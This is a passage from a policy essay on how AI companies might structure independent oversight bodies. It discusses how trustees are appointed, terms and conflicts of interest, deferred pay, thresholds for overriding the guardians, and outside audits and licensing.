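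An AI company could copy the trust and the advance funding fairly easily. Copying the board's powers would achieve less, because a developer cannot undo the harm from a dangerous model the way Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, so an AI board would have to rule before the release. A contract like Meta's also gives weaker protection than Anthropic's Class T share, because courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding money rather than ordering the company to comply.

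### Who chooses the members

In the earlier example, management's influence over appointments lowered the average number of members who would stand up to the company from 2.5 to 1.25 on a five-member Trust. If outside institutions filled two of the five seats without consulting the company, the average would rise to 1.75. One of those institutions could be foreign, since all nine trustees so far have come from American ones. But the company would then have a reason to court those institutions, and a university that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's founders might choose as cautiously as the trustees do.

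Employees or users could elect the body's members. German law lets workers at large companies elect up to half of the supervisory board. An AI company's employees understand its models better than almost any outsider, but many of them own shares, so their representatives could bring back the financial interest that the founders tried to exclude. Users have no such stake, but they have little reason to vote. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes, and fewer than 700,000 of about a billion took part in the last vote, in 2012.

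Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants citizens chosen by lot to make more public decisions. A company cannot easily fill a random panel with its friends, and the panel would look much more like the public than the present trustees do. But it would probably lack technical expertise. If one person in a hundred could follow a technical argument about AI safety, a panel of 12 would have only an 11% chance of including such a person.

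Randomly selected citizens are poorly placed to say whether a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but they have as good a claim as anyone to decide whether that risk is too high. Every few years, a citizens' panel could hear from experts and set the limit, which the governing body would then apply. The company would still have influence through whoever estimated the risk.

### Terms, conflicts and later jobs

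Trustees who need their colleagues' votes every year may avoid causing trouble. A single six-year term would remove that incentive, but a poor trustee would stay longer and a good one would have to leave just as she had learned the job. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, which is a compromise.

The timing of a term limit matters as much as its length. Magnum removed three Ben & Jerry's directors by introducing a limit and counting the years they had already served. A company that wants to reassure people should fix the limit in advance and apply it only to future members. Schuett and colleagues would also allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision they had made.

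The Federal Reserve has a useful rule on later employment. Its governors may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term. This discourages them from leaving early for a job at a bank. Under a similar rule, Cuéllar, who spent about seven months on Anthropic's Trust, could not have become an Anthropic executive in August 2026. But such a rule might deter the AI safety researchers whom the Trust lacks, since many of them earn their living at AI companies.

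Anthropic could also hold its trustees to the test of personal ties it already uses for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. A rule barring the founders from donating to a trustee's employer would be harder to accept, because Brookings might lose a large grant over Bernanke's seat, and Harvard might lose one over Stubbs's. Publishing every such gift would be easier, but it would not stop a trustee from hoping for one.

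### Pay that a disaster would cancel

Guardians without shares lose no money when they make a mistake, but companies could give them something to lose without tying it to the share price. After the 2008 crisis, the Squam Lake Group of financial economists proposed that banks hold back part of their executives' pay for several years and cancel it if the bank failed or needed a rescue. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann proposed tying bankers' pay to the value of the bank's debt as well as its shares. Debt loses value when a bank nears failure but gains little when the bank does well, so an executive paid this way has less reason to gamble.

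An AI company would need a different trigger, because an accident could kill thousands of people without bankrupting the company. The company might put $100,000 of a trustee's fee each year into an outside account, which she would lose if a model released during her term caused a disaster within ten years. After five years she would have $500,000 at risk, so allowing the launch in the earlier example, with its 0.5% chance of an accident, would cost her $2,500 on average.

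The penalty never applies to delays, so a trustee who thought only of this money would try to stop every launch. A sum small enough to avoid that problem is probably also too small to change her mind.

People who own shares would have to put impractically large sums at risk. The director with 0.001% of the company stood to gain $75,000, on average, from that launch, so she would need $15 million at risk to cancel the temptation. A founder with $20 billion in shares would need to risk another $20 billion.

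Someone would also have to decide whether the model had caused the disaster, and a trustee whose deferred pay was at stake would have a reason to play down the first signs of one. The prospect of heavy losses didn't help bank executives see the danger in 2008 either. Deferred pay is more likely to make trustees read a report carefully than to help them spot a risk the report missed.

### How hard should it be to overrule the guardians?

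An override clause limits the harm that guardians can do to investors, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes the guardians less able to serve the mission. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off from a plan if investors strongly object to it. He regards this as an advantage, and it is when the plan is foolish, but the guardians are there to resist investor pressure when the plan would prevent an accident.

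The choice of threshold depends on whether voters can tell a justified delay from a mistaken one. Suppose shareholders with 70% of the votes would oppose a costly delay that was justified, and shareholders with 90% would oppose one that was plainly mistaken. The table shows how different rules would work.

| Votes needed to override | A justified delay | A mistaken delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Shareholders reverse it | Shareholders reverse it |
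| 80% | It stands | Shareholders reverse it |
| 95% | It stands | It stands |
| 80%, but never on safety | It stands | It stands if it counts as a safety decision |
| 60%, after a year's wait | It stands for a year, and longer if new evidence changes enough votes | It stands for a year |

The 80% rule looks ideal here only because the voters are well informed. In practice, they see a delay's costs long before they learn whether the danger was real. If 85% would oppose both the justified delay and the unjustified one, no threshold would let them overturn only the unjustified one.

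The effect of an override threshold also depends on who holds the votes. If the founders control half of them and an override requires 60%, the founders need only another 10% to pass one, and nobody else can pass one without their support.

Excluding safety decisions from the shareholders' override would let them correct waste or a reckless dismissal without giving them a say over model releases. But people would then argue about what counts as a safety decision, and guardians could apply the label to any decision they wanted to protect.

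Clearer rules about when the body can intervene would settle some of these arguments. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, recommends letting guardians block specific actions, such as a sale of the company or a release that exceeds a defined level of risk. The rule should be precise enough for a court to tell whether the company defied the veto. Variant adds that the veto is useless if the company can remove the people who hold it. Even a precise rule would not cover a danger that nobody thought to define, and the company itself may run the tests that decide whether a model has exceeded the limit.

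A waiting period temporarily protects every kind of decision, giving the guardians time to publish their evidence and letting tempers cool. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic plans something similar, with directors serving staggered three-year terms after its founders have gone. If shareholders elect a third of a board each year, opponents must win two annual elections to replace a majority.

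If the guardians are wrong, a year's delay would cost the owners $60 billion, at the earlier figure of $15 billion for three months, and competitors would keep working in the meantime. A waiting period of three to six months might be long enough for an outside team to repeat the disputed tests. The company could also let shareholders reverse a single decision without dismissing the guardians who made it. Shareholders would probably use that power more often than the power to dismiss, but the guardians would continue their oversight after being overruled.

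Rules with no override can still be changed. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement.

### Leaving less to the board

Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on most companies to appoint guardians voluntarily without an override clause that would greatly weaken the guardians. Four newer measures rely on people outside the board.

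| Measure | What it can compel | What it cannot do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit requirement, from 2028 | Developers covered by the law must undergo an audit | Stop a release because the auditor is worried |
| California's auditor registry, created in 2026 | At most, it can set conditions for auditors who want to be listed | Make a developer hire an auditor or follow the advice |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing in law, because it is voluntary | Punish a company that breaks its promises |
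| Embedded evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Only what the companies agree to in their contracts | Delay a model, unless the company gives them that power |

An audit would help the guardians most if the auditor reported to them directly, because they could then compare the findings with what management had told them. But auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to please it. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy for this in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work afterwards. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. A state could use a registry to assign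 AI auditors in the same way, but few people can audit a frontier model, and many of those people have probably worked for a company that makes one.

Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but a court could not order it to comply. Companies can therefore sign it easily, but a trustee would find it hard to rely on in a dispute with management.

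Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they could spot a problem while a model is still in training, months before an annual audit would. But they could come to think like the staff they sit beside, and a company that can end their contracts has some influence over what they report. Regular rotation and a right to take concerns straight to the guardians would reduce both risks.

None of these changes solves the problem of competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators but refuses to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A legal duty that covers every large developer avoids this problem, at least where it applies.

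An agency that could refuse a licence, as the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, could stop a dangerous model regardless of who sat on the company's board. It would need evaluators as skilled as the companies' own, and would have to compete with AI companies' pay to hire them. The industry could also gain too much influence over the agency, and the agency's mistakes would affect every developer, whereas a mistake by Anthropic's board holds back only Anthropic.
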